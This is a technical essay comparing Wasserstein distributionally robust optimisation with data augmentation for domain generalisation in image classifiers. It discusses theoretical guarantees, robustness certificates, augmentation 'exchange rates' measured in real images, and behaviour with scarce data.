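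The large study by Wiles and colleagues gives the strongest support for choosing transformations to suit each problem, because colour changes that were essential for coloured objects reduced performance on images of cells. The best method also changed with the dataset and the shift, which counts against choosing a method by its average rank on benchmarks.

A model can sometimes learn a change that nobody can write down as a simple transformation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* develops training algorithms around learned "models of natural variation", and in some experiments applies a model learned on one dataset to another. For instance, a developer might learn how snow changes pictures of roads in one city and apply that change to pictures from another. This requires examples of the change, but they don't have to come from the domain where the classifier will be used.

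The augmentations also have to suit the source domain. Cugu and colleagues designed their corruptions for photographs, which contain plenty of colour and texture to remove. They warn that the same corruptions may not suit a model trained on sketches, which contain much less information.

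## What the mathematical guarantees cover

Pixel searches do worse than standard transformations on the benchmarks, but part of DRO's appeal is that it has theorems that bound a model's loss on data it has not seen. Most of these theorems concern new data from the source domain, and they cover a different domain only under a condition that a developer usually cannot check.

Let $P$ be the source population, the endless supply from which the $n$ training examples came, and let $Q$ be a new domain. Let $\mathcal{L}_n(\theta,\rho)$ be the worst average loss of model $\theta$ over all distributions within radius $\rho$ of the training examples. There are two guarantees a developer might want:

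$$\text{source guarantee: } \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \le \mathcal{L}_n(\theta,\rho) \qquad\quad \text{new-domain guarantee: } \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \mathcal{L}_n(\theta,\rho).$$

The source-domain guarantee protects against overfitting. ERM picks the model with the lowest loss on one sample, so its training loss underestimates its true loss on average. Kuhn and colleagues call this the optimizer's curse. The robust training loss is higher, and the theorems show how large the radius must be for it to exceed the true loss.

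If the new domain $Q$ lies in the ball, its loss is at most $\mathcal{L}_n$, which is by definition the highest loss in the ball. The theorems don't bound the loss on $Q$ if it lies outside.

### Whether the new domain lies in the ball

To measure how far $Q$ is from the training data, a developer needs data from $Q$. If those data have labels, measuring the model's loss on them directly is easier and makes the bound unnecessary. If they have no labels, the developer can compare the inputs but must assume that labels depend on inputs in the same way as in the training data.

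By comparing average images, a developer can sometimes tell that a new domain lies outside the radius the guarantee covers. Suppose the new domain's average image is brighter than MNIST's by 0.5 in each of its 3,072 values. The average transport cost between the two domains is at least half the squared distance between their average images, or 384, so the guarantee covers the new domain only if the radius is at least 384.

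A ball that large is useless if distance is measured between pixel values. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) reports that MNIST digits, taken as lists of 784 pixel values, have an average length of 9.21. After enlargement to 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, replacing every digit with one from another class would have a transport cost of at most about 350 per image. The ball would therefore include a dataset in which every image shows a different digit from its label. A model that reads digits perfectly would get every image wrong, so a bound that covers this dataset can't be low for any good model.

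The infinite penalty for changing a label also forces every distribution in the ball to have the same class proportions as the training sample. A random sample rarely matches its source population exactly in these proportions, so even the source population usually lies outside the ball, however large the radius. A large but finite penalty avoids this, but it lets the worst case contain some wrong labels.

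### Why the first theorems needed a large radius

The first general proof of the source guarantee made the ball large enough to contain $P$ itself with high probability. As Gao (2020) explains in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, this requires a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$ when the data have $d > 2$ dimensions and the radius is measured as a distance. For 32-by-32 colour images, $d = 3{,}072$, and the factor hardly falls as the dataset grows:

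| Training examples $n$ | $n^{-1/3072}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9985 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.997 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9955 | 0.001 |

Halving the factor in the middle column would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images, a number with 925 digits.

A better estimate of the distance cannot solve this. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result that, for a population spread over a $d$-dimensional region, the distance from the population to a distribution on $n$ points can shrink no faster than $n^{-1/d}$, even if someone chooses the points with full knowledge of the population. This is because covering a $d$-dimensional cube takes roughly $r^{-d}$ small balls of radius $r$, so $n$ points leave gaps of about $n^{-1/d}$.

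Real images fill only a small part of the space of pixel values, so the relevant dimension is probably much lower than 3,072. But if digits varied in only 15 independent ways, the factor at $n = 10{,}000$ would still be 0.54.

### How the radius fell to $1/\sqrt{n}$

The source guarantee only requires the worst loss in the ball to exceed the loss under $P$, so the ball need not contain $P$. For a fixed model, the loss under $P$ is a single number, and the average loss over $n$ independent examples typically differs from it by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss, whatever the number of pixels in the images.

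With a small radius $r$, measured as a distance, DRO adds roughly $r\sqrt{G}$ to the training loss, where $G$ is the mean squared gradient. The addition matches the typical sampling error when

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{G}\,\sqrt{n}}.$$

If $\sigma = 1$, $\sqrt{G} = 2$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this radius is 0.005. A few times that much would give high confidence.

This reasoning fails if the loss varies between examples but has no slope at any of them. Suppose the data form two separate clusters, and the loss is 0 throughout one and 1 throughout the other. Moving the examples slightly doesn't change the loss, so DRO with a small radius adds nothing to it, yet the sample may contain too few examples from the cluster with the higher loss. A theorem has to exclude such cases and hold for every model that training might select, not just one fixed in advance.

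Gao excludes them with a condition on the source population. Any other distribution must lie within a Wasserstein distance of $\sqrt{\tau \cdot \mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is its divergence from the population and $\tau$ is a constant. For Wasserstein distance based on plain distance, every population with a bounded range satisfies this condition. For the version based on squared distance, the condition is stricter and two separate clusters violate it. With further assumptions about the smoothness of the loss, Gao proves that, with high probability and for all models in the class at once,

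$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \le \mathcal{L}_n + \epsilon_n,$$

with a radius of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and a leftover error $\epsilon_n$ of order $1/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. Blanchet and colleagues had earlier justified the same rate, but only in the limit of infinite data, and others had proved it for linear models.

The simpler of Gao's two proofs gives a radius of order $\sqrt{p/n}$, where $p$ is the number of model parameters and $n$ is the number of training examples. For a network with a million parameters and 10,000 training images, $\sqrt{p/n}$ is 10, so the rate alone provides little assurance. Gao's second proof uses a finer measure of the model's complexity and avoids the dependence on $p$ in some cases.

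Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed the leftover error. Their proof starts from the dual formula, which expresses $\mathcal{L}_n$ as a minimum over the penalty $\gamma$. Suppose that the best penalty is at least $\gamma_{\text{low}}$. Suppose also that, for every such penalty, the sample average of the robust surrogate loss $\phi_\gamma$ falls short of its population average by at most $\gamma a_n$. Then, with $\rho$ in units of cost,

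$$\mathcal{L}_n(\theta,\rho) = \min_{\gamma \ge \gamma_{\text{low}}}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \frac1n\sum_i \phi_\gamma(z_i)\Big\} \;\ge\; \min_{\gamma \ge \gamma_{\text{low}}}\big\{\gamma(\rho - a_n) + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma]\big\} \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_P(\theta,\rho-a_n),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the worst loss in a ball around the population. Sampling error therefore acts like a small reduction in the radius. As long as $\rho \ge a_n$, the smaller ball still contains $P$, so the source guarantee holds with no error term.

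The amount $a_n$ is of order $1/(\gamma_{\text{low}}\sqrt{n})$, so the proof depends on keeping the penalty away from zero. Azizian and colleagues show that $\gamma_{\text{low}}$ grows like $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ as the radius shrinks. The condition $\rho \ge a_n$ then requires $\sqrt{\rho}$, the radius measured as a distance, to be at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The rest of the radius protects against a change of domain. The robust training loss also bounds the loss on every domain $Q$ whose transport cost from the source population is at most $\sqrt{\rho}\,(\sqrt{\rho} - s_n)$, where $s_n$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $\rho = 1$ and $s_n = 0.1$, the guarantee covers domains with a transport cost of up to 0.9. A larger dataset brings this limit closer to 1 but never above it.

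These results need a cost based on squared distance and a twice-differentiable loss. This rules out networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero.

### A theorem for ordinary neural networks

Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, extended the source guarantee to losses with kinks and to many other costs. They assume the following:

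- The training examples are independent draws from $P$, and all possible data lie in a compact set. Pixel values between 0 and 1 meet the second requirement.
- The cost is finite and continuous, and it is zero only between identical examples.
- The losses of the candidate models are continuous and form a compact set with finite complexity $I$. A network whose parameters have bounded size meets this requirement, and $I$ then grows with the square root of the number of parameters.
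- The critical radius $\rho_{\text{crit}}$, defined below, is positive.

Let $M$ be the largest absolute loss of any candidate model on any possible example. Then, for some $\gamma_{\text{low}} > 0$, the inequality $\mathcal{L}_n(\theta,\rho) \ge \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]$ holds for all models at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$n > \frac{16(\alpha+\beta)^2}{\rho_{\text{crit}}^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho > \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}},$$

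where

$$\alpha = 48\Big(M+\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{low}}}\Big)\Big(I+\frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{low}}}\Big) + \frac{2M}{\gamma_{\text{low}}}\sqrt{2\log\frac{2}{\delta}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{96\,I}{\gamma_{\text{low}}} + \frac{4M}{\gamma_{\text{low}}}\sqrt{2\log\frac{4}{\delta}}.$$

The radius here is in units of cost. If the cost is distance, the radius shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$ in distance. If the cost is squared distance, a radius of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ corresponds to a distance of order $n^{-1/4}$. At $n = 10{,}000$, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, ten times the factor in Azizian and colleagues' result. So the wider theorem is weaker for the squared cost that most practical methods use, though its rate is still far better than $n^{-1/d}$.

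The critical radius is the average cost of moving each example to the nearest point where the model's loss is highest, for whichever model makes this cost smallest:

$$\rho_{\text{crit}} = \inf_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\min\{c(Z,z^\star) : z^\star \text{ maximises } \ell(\theta;\cdot)\}\big].$$

In the three-point example, the points are 0, 1 and 2, the loss is $x^2/2$ and the cost of moving a point is half the squared distance. If every data point must lie between −6 and 6, the highest possible loss is 18, at either end. The costs of moving the three points to 6 are 18, 12.5 and 8, which average about 12.8. At any radius above that average, the worst-case loss is 18. The bound is still true, but it gives no information beyond the maximum possible loss. With many candidate models, the bound becomes uninformative in this way for at least one of them once the radius passes $\rho_{\text{crit}}$.

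A developer therefore needs a radius above $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ but well below $\rho_{\text{crit}}$, and for a small dataset no such radius may exist. For example, suppose $M$, $I$ and $\rho_{\text{crit}}$ all equal 1. Ignoring every term that contains $\gamma_{\text{low}}$ gives $\alpha = 48$ and $\beta = 0$, so $n$ must exceed $16 \times 48^2 = 36{,}864$. That is more than three times the 10,000 digits in the usual experiment and about 25 times the 1,499 photographs on which Cugu and colleagues trained their PACS models. If $\gamma_{\text{low}}$ is also 1 and the confidence is 95%, the full formula requires about 2.6 million examples.

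These values are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for a network such as LeNet. The true values probably aren't smaller overall, because $I$ grows with the number of parameters. Le and Malick calculate $\gamma_{\text{low}}$ for linear models. For logistic regression, they guarantee only that it is at least $\omega/(8(1+e^{D\Omega}))$, where $D$ limits the size of the inputs and $\omega$ and $\Omega$ are the smallest and largest squared lengths of the weight vector. With $\omega = 1$ and $D\Omega = 5$, this lower bound is 0.0008. Since $\alpha$ contains $1/\gamma_{\text{low}}^2$, the required $n$ becomes extremely large. The constants come from a proof designed for generality, and Le and Malick expect that work on specific models could improve them. With the current constants, the theorem supports the rate at which a developer should shrink the radius, but it can't be used to choose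 a radius for a given dataset.

### Where practical training departs from the theorems

The theorems assume that the program finds the worst case exactly. Sinha and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. An incomplete search makes the computed loss too low, so it may no longer be an upper bound. In the three-point example with $\gamma = 3$, if the search moves each point only half as far as it should, the mean surrogate loss is 1.146 instead of 1.25. The supposed bound at a radius of 0.208 is then 1.771, which is below the true worst case of 1.875.

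A large enough penalty solves this problem, because the search then has a single peak. For their MNIST network, Sinha and colleagues replaced ReLU units with a smoother kind and chose a penalty for which this condition held on 98% of the training images. However, a large penalty means a small radius. Their method did as well as or better than other adversarial training methods against imperceptible changes to the images, but worse against large ones. Some of Volpi and colleagues' experiments use far smaller penalties, which do not ensure a single peak.

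Training a neural network is also a non-convex problem, so the program may not find the best model. Sinha and colleagues prove only that it approaches a point where the average gradient is close to zero. This is less serious than an incomplete search, because the source guarantee holds for every model in the class, including one that is not fully optimised. However, the developer cannot be sure that no other model has a lower bound.

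A more basic difficulty is that the theorems require a cost fixed before anyone sees the data, while ADA's cost is a distance between network features, which change during training. A radius of 1 may therefore mean something different after the first round than after the third. Two different images can also have identical features, which breaks the requirement that the cost be zero only between identical examples. A developer could freeze the features after training and compute a bound on fresh source data, but the bound would cover only changes that those features can represent.

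The altered images that ADA adds to its dataset are also not independent draws from the source, so the theorems do not apply to the loss reported after several rounds.

### Certificates for a finished model

A developer can leave the training process aside and ask how badly a finished model could do within a given distance. Sinha and colleagues answer this with a robustness certificate. They show that, with high probability and for every model, radius and penalty at once,

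$$\mathcal{L}_P(\theta,\rho) \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i) + \epsilon_n.$$

To compute the first two terms, the program picks a penalty, searches for the worst version of each example and averages the results. In the three-point example with $\gamma = 3$, their sum is $3\rho + 1.25$, which equals the true worst case at a radius of 0.208. At a radius of 0.833, the sum is 3.75, while the true worst case is 3.33. The certificate is valid at every radius but tightest at the radius the search reaches.

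The error term $\epsilon_n$ accounts for the difference between the sample and the population. It grows with the complexity of the model, and for smooth losses it is of order $\sqrt{p/n}$. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may make the bound too large for practical use in security-critical applications. They leave it out of the plots in which the certificate closely follows the worst-case loss measured on test data. The plots are therefore evidence that the first two terms estimate the worst-case loss well, but not that the full bound is a useful guarantee for the population.

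The error term disappears if the developer limits the claim to a fixed collection of test images. The first two terms then bound the loss on any slightly moved version of those images. This guarantee holds if the search is exact, but only for those images.

In *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022) used a certificate of this kind to evaluate domain generalisation methods. They measured distance between features in the last hidden layer, where the search is easier, and chose the penalty that gave the tightest bound for each radius. Because the scale of features is arbitrary, they divided every distance by the distance from the source data to the nearest set of points that the model misclassifies. The worst-case accuracy is therefore zero at a distance of 1.

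In one experiment, they trained ResNet-50 networks on the cartoons and sketches in PACS and tested them on art paintings and photographs. Two of their methods, WM and G2DM, make the features of the source domains more alike. The table compares the actual cross-entropy loss on each unseen domain with the certified loss at the same distance. "With DRO" means that Mehra and colleagues also trained the network on worst-case features, using the largest of three radii:

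| Method | Unseen domain | Accuracy (%) | Actual loss | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WM | Art | 73.2 | 0.82 | 2.63 |
| WM with DRO | Art | 74.2 | 0.88 | 1.53 |
| WM | Photographs | 91.6 | 0.35 | 2.14 |
| WM with DRO | Photographs | 89.4 | 0.48 | 1.27 |
| G2DM | Art | 75.7 | 1.16 | 11.57 |
| G2DM with DRO | Art | 70.7 | 1.05 | 8.26 |

For G2DM on art, the certified loss is 11.57, ten times the actual loss. A model that gave all seven categories equal probability would have a loss of 1.95, so the certificate doesn't rule out a model much worse than guessing. DRO improves WM's certified losses, bringing them below 1.95.

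However, none of these certificates guarantees any accuracy. A misclassified image has a loss of at least $\log 2$, or 0.69, because the model gives the correct label a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.69 or more can therefore occur even if every image is misclassified, and all the certified losses in the table are above that level.

The certificates also do not predict how well a model does on real domains. For G2DM, accuracy on unseen domains at a distance of about 1.2 ranged from 75% to 90%, although worst-case accuracy is already zero at a distance of 1. In another experiment, Mehra and colleagues trained WM on MNIST digits rotated by 0 and 15 degrees. On digits rotated by 45 degrees, DRO lowered the certified loss from 3.76 to 1.77, but accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.5%.

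Mehra and colleagues take the gap between certified and actual loss as a warning that testing on a few benchmarks can miss serious failures. That is fair if an adversary or an unlucky environment could produce something like the worst case. For changes such as a new drawing style, the gap suggests that the certified loss is far higher than the loss a model is likely to have in practice. The table also depends on knowing how far each unseen domain is from the source, which Mehra and colleagues could calculate only because they had data from the unseen domains.

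### What the theory of augmentation promises

The main theorem for standard augmentation concerns symmetries of the data. Suppose that a random transformation $g$ leaves the distribution unchanged, so that $gX$ is distributed exactly like $X$. Mirror images of everyday photographs come close to this. Let $h(X)$ be any quantity that training averages over the examples, such as one entry of the gradient, and let $\bar h(X)$ be its average over all transformed versions of $X$. Then $\bar h$ has the same mean as $h$, and

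$$\operatorname{Var}[h(X)] = \operatorname{Var}[\bar h(X)] + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_g\big(h(gX)\big)\big].$$

The last term is the variation among versions of the same example. It cannot be negative, so averaging over transformations never increases the variance. If 40% of the variance comes from differences between versions, averaging removes that 40%, which improves precision as much as two-thirds more data would.

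A false symmetry adds bias, making the mean of $\bar h$ differ from the mean of $h$. The difference is at most the steepness of $h$ times the average Wasserstein distance between the transformed and the original data. This bound follows from the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, which Kuhn and colleagues use to show how errors in a distribution affect the loss. Unlike the variance of an average, the bias does not shrink as the dataset grows.

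Suppose that augmentation lowers the variance from 1 to 0.6 and adds a bias of 0.05. The expected squared error of an average over $n$ examples is then

$$\frac{1}{n} \;\text{ without augmentation} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.0025 + \frac{0.6}{n} \;\text{ with it.}$$

Augmentation helps with fewer than 160 examples and hurts with more.

Like the theory of vicinal risk, this theorem is about the source population, so it doesn't justify the transformations that matter most for unseen domains. Under the theorem, recolouring MNIST digits is a false symmetry, even though it leaves every label correct.

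For changes on the developer's list, the average error rate on augmented images limits how high the error rate can be. TrivialAugment draws one of 14 transformations with equal probability, so its average error rate is the mean of 14 separate error rates, none of which can be more than 14 times the mean. Rotation is one of the 14, so a model that gets 2% of the augmented images wrong gets at most 28% wrong in a domain made entirely of rotated source images, apart from sampling error, as long as the angles vary as they do in TrivialAugment. The same limit holds for any other mixture of the 14 transformations with TrivialAugment's distribution of strengths. The developer still can't check whether the next domain is such a mixture, but a list of named transformations is easier to compare with what is known about a camera or a scanner than a radius in feature space is.

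Standard augmentation gives no bound for changes outside its list of transformations, however small they are. In the DRO-Augment experiments, for example, tiny changes to the pixels made networks trained with Mixup misclassify most MNIST digits. A Wasserstein ball of modest radius contains such changes, and DRO's guarantees are most useful against them.

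## How the two approaches behave when data are scarce

A small training set may not represent its own domain well, let alone a new one. DRO is meant to guard against this, but it constructs its worst case from the same few examples. Suppose a hospital has three labelled heart scans, all of small hearts. A Wasserstein ball around them contains altered versions of those three scans. It includes large hearts only if the radius is large enough, and even then the search does not favour a larger heart over any other change that moves the data equally far and has the same effect on the loss. The theorems also require a larger radius when the sample is smaller, which makes the worst case more pessimistic.

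Standard augmentation adds knowledge from outside the sample. For example, a developer who has only three heart scans but knows that hearts vary in size can enlarge the scans by random amounts. But the developer may be wrong about which changes are harmless, and three scans leave hardly any data for checking.

### An exchange rate between augmentation and real data

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measure the value of an augmentation as a number of real images. They train networks on subsets of different sizes, with and without the augmentation, and fit a curve of the form $f(x) = ax^{-c} + b$ to each set of accuracies, where $x$ is the number of training images. The number of extra images that the augmentation is worth is then

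$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big) - x.$$

Here $f_{\text{aug}}(x)$ is the accuracy with augmentation, and $f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}$ converts it into the number of images ordinary training would need for the same accuracy. For example, suppose accuracy without augmentation follows $0.95 - 20/\sqrt{x}$, which gives 75% with 10,000 images and 85% with 40,000. An augmentation that raises accuracy to 85% with 10,000 images is then worth 30,000 extra images.

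The main experiments used CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. After removing duplicates and all CIFAR-10 images, Geiping and colleagues had 193,523 training images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of 1,000 to 192,000 images, training each for 60,000 steps.

TrivialAugment, combined with horizontal flips and random crops, helped most with about 50,000 training images, where it was as useful as adding roughly 100,000 more. Its benefit fell quickly as the dataset grew further. Flips alone helped less at first but kept helping up to about 350,000 images.

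Geiping and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between diversity and consistency with the real data. When they replaced each of 48,000 images with a single altered copy, flipped copies were worth 99% as many originals, while copies altered by TrivialAugment were worth only 72% as many. Strong changes add variety that a small dataset lacks, but they also shift the distribution, and that shift matters more once there are enough real images. The earlier calculation of bias and variance predicts the same pattern. The strongest changes are not necessarily best for the smallest datasets, however, since Cubuk and colleagues found that small training sets did best with weaker distortions.

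These figures are uncertain. The 350,000 is an extrapolation, because the dataset has fewer than 200,000 images, and the 100,000 comes from the fitted curves. Geiping and colleagues also interpolated between the measured accuracies. By that method, the same combination makes 48,000 images worth about 192,000, a gain of 144,000. Flips and crops without TrivialAugment give a gain of about 134,000, and TrivialAugment without them gives 54,000. So two very simple changes, flips and crops, produced most of the benefit on new images from the source domain.

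### When more data from the source cannot catch up

The exchange rates are very different on other test sets. The table shows how many times its real size a training set of 48,000 images was worth on each test set. The CIFAR-10 test images differ slightly from CINIC-10 images because the creators of the two datasets processed them differently, and CIFAR-10-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur.

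| Augmentation | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Flips and crops | 3.79 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | No limit |
| TrivialAugment | 2.12 | 4.78 | No limit |
| TrivialAugment, flips and crops | 4.00 | 7.60 | No limit |

"No limit" means that the augmented network was more accurate than ordinary training would ever be, according to the fitted curve. In the invented example above, the curve never exceeds 95%, so no number of extra images would match an augmentation that reached 96%. This happened on CIFAR-10-C for TrivialAugment with flips and crops when there were more than about 3,000 training images. RandAugment and AugMix also improved accuracy more than any number of extra images from the source domain would.

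The ceiling is also an extrapolation, but a plausible one, because a network would learn little about blurred photographs from thousands more clean ones. Blurring the training images was also enough to exceed the ceiling, and several of the test corruptions are forms of blur. The result therefore shows how valuable augmentation is when it resembles the shift at test time, but it is weaker evidence about shifts to sketches or house numbers.

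Flips and crops had the opposite effect. On new images from the source domain, a network trained with them did as well as one trained without them on nearly four times as many images. On corrupted images, it did only as well as one trained without them on 12,000 images. A developer who chose augmentations by the network's accuracy on source data would have kept flips and crops.

None of the augmentations in this study was a worst-case search, so there is no comparable figure for ADA or AdvST.

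### When the added knowledge is wrong

Geiping and colleagues also found that, with random horizontal flips, 48,000 MNIST digits were only as useful for training as about 19,000 unaugmented digits. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, 48,000 examples with flips were as useful as fewer than 8,000 without, presumably because a mirrored b looks like a d. With TrivialAugment alone, the MNIST digits were as useful as 1.16 times as many unaugmented digits, but adding flips and crops reduced this to 0.21 times.

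Noise can also be the wrong augmentation. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports tests of networks trained on CT or MRI images with random noise added at ten strengths. None of the strengths improved accuracy on images from other scanners, and the noise reduced accuracy on images from the original scanner. The paper's explanation is that the noisy images no longer resembled those from either scanner.

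An unrealistic change can still be useful. In another of Geiping and colleagues' experiments, each class consisted of rotated copies of a single photograph. Rotation cannot produce a mirrored or cropped picture, so flips and crops created images that could not occur in the test data. Random crops still improved accuracy greatly. Unlike a mirrored b, a cropped photograph keeps its correct label because it is still recognisably the same photograph.

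### Later evidence on exchange rates

No later study seems to have repeated these measurements directly, but a few have related results. *Equally Critical* (2025) describes experiments that varied the number of images per class. In ordinary training, crops of random size and position helped most when images were few, while other augmentations sometimes did not help at all. This agrees with the finding that an augmentation's value depends on dataset size, but it also suggests that not every augmentation is useful when data are scarce.

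A second result comes from *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), which trained networks to predict the forces between atoms using 100 passes over 1% of the available data. Without augmentation, the networks eventually overfitted, and further computation no longer reduced the loss at the earlier rate. With augmentation, the loss kept falling along the same curve as in training on fresh data. Augmentation may work so well here because physical laws have exact symmetries, whereas recolouring a photograph relies on a person's judgement.

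For language models, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a similar quantity. If a developer has $D$ fresh tokens (pieces of text) and $D'$ repeated, paraphrased or synthetic ones, the formula for the loss treats them as

$$D + \eta D'$$

fresh tokens, where $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. This range assumes that derived data never do harm and are never worth more than fresh data. Geiping and colleagues' results break the first assumption on MNIST and the second on CIFAR-10-C, so the formula would need a wider range to describe a change of domain.

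### Whether worst-case training needs more data

Research on imperceptible changes to images suggests that worst-case training may need more examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that, in a simple model of data, learning to withstand such changes can take far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm. They found a similar gap on popular image datasets.

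A small calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose images have 10,000 pixels, and the average pixel value is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 5 on every pixel. A simple classifier weights each pixel by its average value in the training images, after reversing the sign of the pixel values in the second class. It predicts the class of a new image from the sign of the weighted sum of its pixels. An attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5.

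| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 0% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | About 30% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | Over 99% |

With one training image, the weights are mostly noise. This does little harm on ordinary images, because the errors in 10,000 weights largely cancel. An attacker, however, can change every pixel in the direction that lowers the total for the correct class. The total then falls by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and noise makes that sum larger. Training on more images reduces the noise, so the same attack lowers the total by less.

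According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), the size of the gap depends on the distribution of the data, and studies of linear classifiers relate it to the number of features and the distance between the classes. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) compared the errors that robust and ordinary classifiers make on unaltered test data. They proved that, for two simple kinds of data, more examples can widen the difference before eventually narrowing it, and they saw the same effect in experiments with linear regression. A developer therefore can't assume that a few more examples will narrow this difference.

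These results concern tiny changes and, for Schmidt and colleagues, worst-case accuracy. A developer preparing a model for a new domain may train on worst-case images without needing the model to get all of them right. The theory suggests that robustness throughout a Wasserstein ball is hard to learn from a few examples, but it does not show that ADA makes a model worse on sketches when there are few photographs to train on.

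### Linear models with few examples

Linear models are a natural choice for small datasets, and for them the effect of Wasserstein DRO can be written down. Take logistic regression with weights $\theta$ and labels $y = \pm 1$, and let the cost of moving an example be plain distance, with an infinite cost for changing its label. The loss $\log(1+e^{-y\theta^\top x})$ never rises faster than $\|\theta\|_2$ per unit of distance. If $\gamma \ge \|\theta\|_2$, moving an example therefore never pays. If $\gamma$ is smaller, moving it ever further in the right direction makes the gain unlimited. The best bound uses $\gamma = \|\theta\|_2$, and the worst average loss within radius $\rho$ is

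$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\big(1+e^{-y_i\theta^\top x_i}\big) + \rho\,\|\theta\|_2.$$

DRO thus becomes a standard penalty on large weights. The penalty can help considerably when the sample is small, because it discourages the model from fitting noise. But it does not depend on the examples, so it gives the model no information about which features will change in a new domain.

For squared error, random noise in every direction has a similar effect. With few examples, unstructured noise and this form of DRO therefore act largely as two alternative regularisers, and how strongly the developer applies either one may matter more than which one they choose.

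Knowledge about the shift makes a clearer difference. Suppose a developer knows that scanners differ in brightness, and that brightening an image means moving it in direction $u$. Adding random shifts along $u$, with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$, raises the average squared error by

$$\eta^2(\theta^\top u)^2.$$

Augmentation with random shifts along the brightness direction $u$ penalises only the model's reliance on brightness, while DRO's general penalty also shrinks useful weights. DRO can use the same knowledge through a transport cost that is low for movement along $u$, so the advantage of augmentation here comes from knowing $u$ and not from averaging over random shifts.

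Few published experiments seem to compare Wasserstein-robust linear or logistic models with augmentation at very small sample sizes. Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers with f-divergence sets, so their results do not settle how the two methods compare.

### AdvST with fewer paintings

Zheng and colleagues trained models on fractions of the art paintings in PACS and measured average accuracy on the photographs, cartoons and sketches. AdvST beat ADA at every fraction, and the version with the entropy term, AdvST-ME, beat ME-ADA. The differences were largest at small fractions.

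This is consistent with human knowledge of which image changes are harmless mattering more when there are fewer images to learn from. The test mainly supports searching over transformations instead of pixels. It does not show that the search became more useful as data became scarcer, because it did not include RandAugment or the same transformations at random strengths.

### A Wasserstein method for a few labelled images

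In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2022) present WDRDG, a DRO method that is designed for small samples and needs several source domains. They argue that augmentation suits this setting badly because the generated images would outnumber the few originals and the artificial changes would largely determine what the model learns.

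WDRDG gives each class its own ambiguity set. For the class "dog", for instance, it computes a barycentre, a kind of average of the dog images from all source domains under the Wasserstein distance. The set's radius is the distance from this average to the furthest source domain. The differences between source domains therefore determine how large a shift the model must withstand.

This rule can make the radius too large when samples are small, because a handful of dogs from each domain may differ greatly by chance. On VLCS, the benchmark of four photograph collections, the two radii for every pair of the five classes added up to more than the distance between the averages. The worst-case distributions for dogs and chairs could then be identical, and no classifier could separate them. WDRDG therefore requires the worst-case distributions of any two classes to stay at least a distance $\delta$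 apart, with $\delta$ chosen on validation data.

At test time, WDRDG also uses the unlabelled images of the new domain. It matches them to the averaged source images with the smallest total distance, then classifies each one according to its matches. Because of this adaptation, the method is not domain generalisation in the strict sense.

The experiments used 2 to 25 labelled images per class from each of three source domains, with features from pretrained networks. Wang and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random samples. The average accuracies on the unseen domain, in per cent, were:

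| Training images per class and domain | PACS, no adaptation | PACS, with adaptation | VLCS, no adaptation | VLCS, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.1 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 41.8 | 47.6 | 44.8 | 48.8 |
| 15 | 42.4 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 50.3 |

With fewer than ten images per class, the full WDRDG method beat all four baselines by at least 4.7% on average on PACS, probably relative to the baseline's accuracy, as the paper's other percentages are. Its lead over MLDG, a meta-learning method, was largest with two images per class, and on VLCS it disappeared at around ten. Much of WDRDG's lead may come from seeing the new domain's images, since adapting to them was enough on its own to raise accuracy on PACS by 12% in relative terms at five images per class. Random guessing would give about 14% accuracy on PACS and 20% on VLCS.

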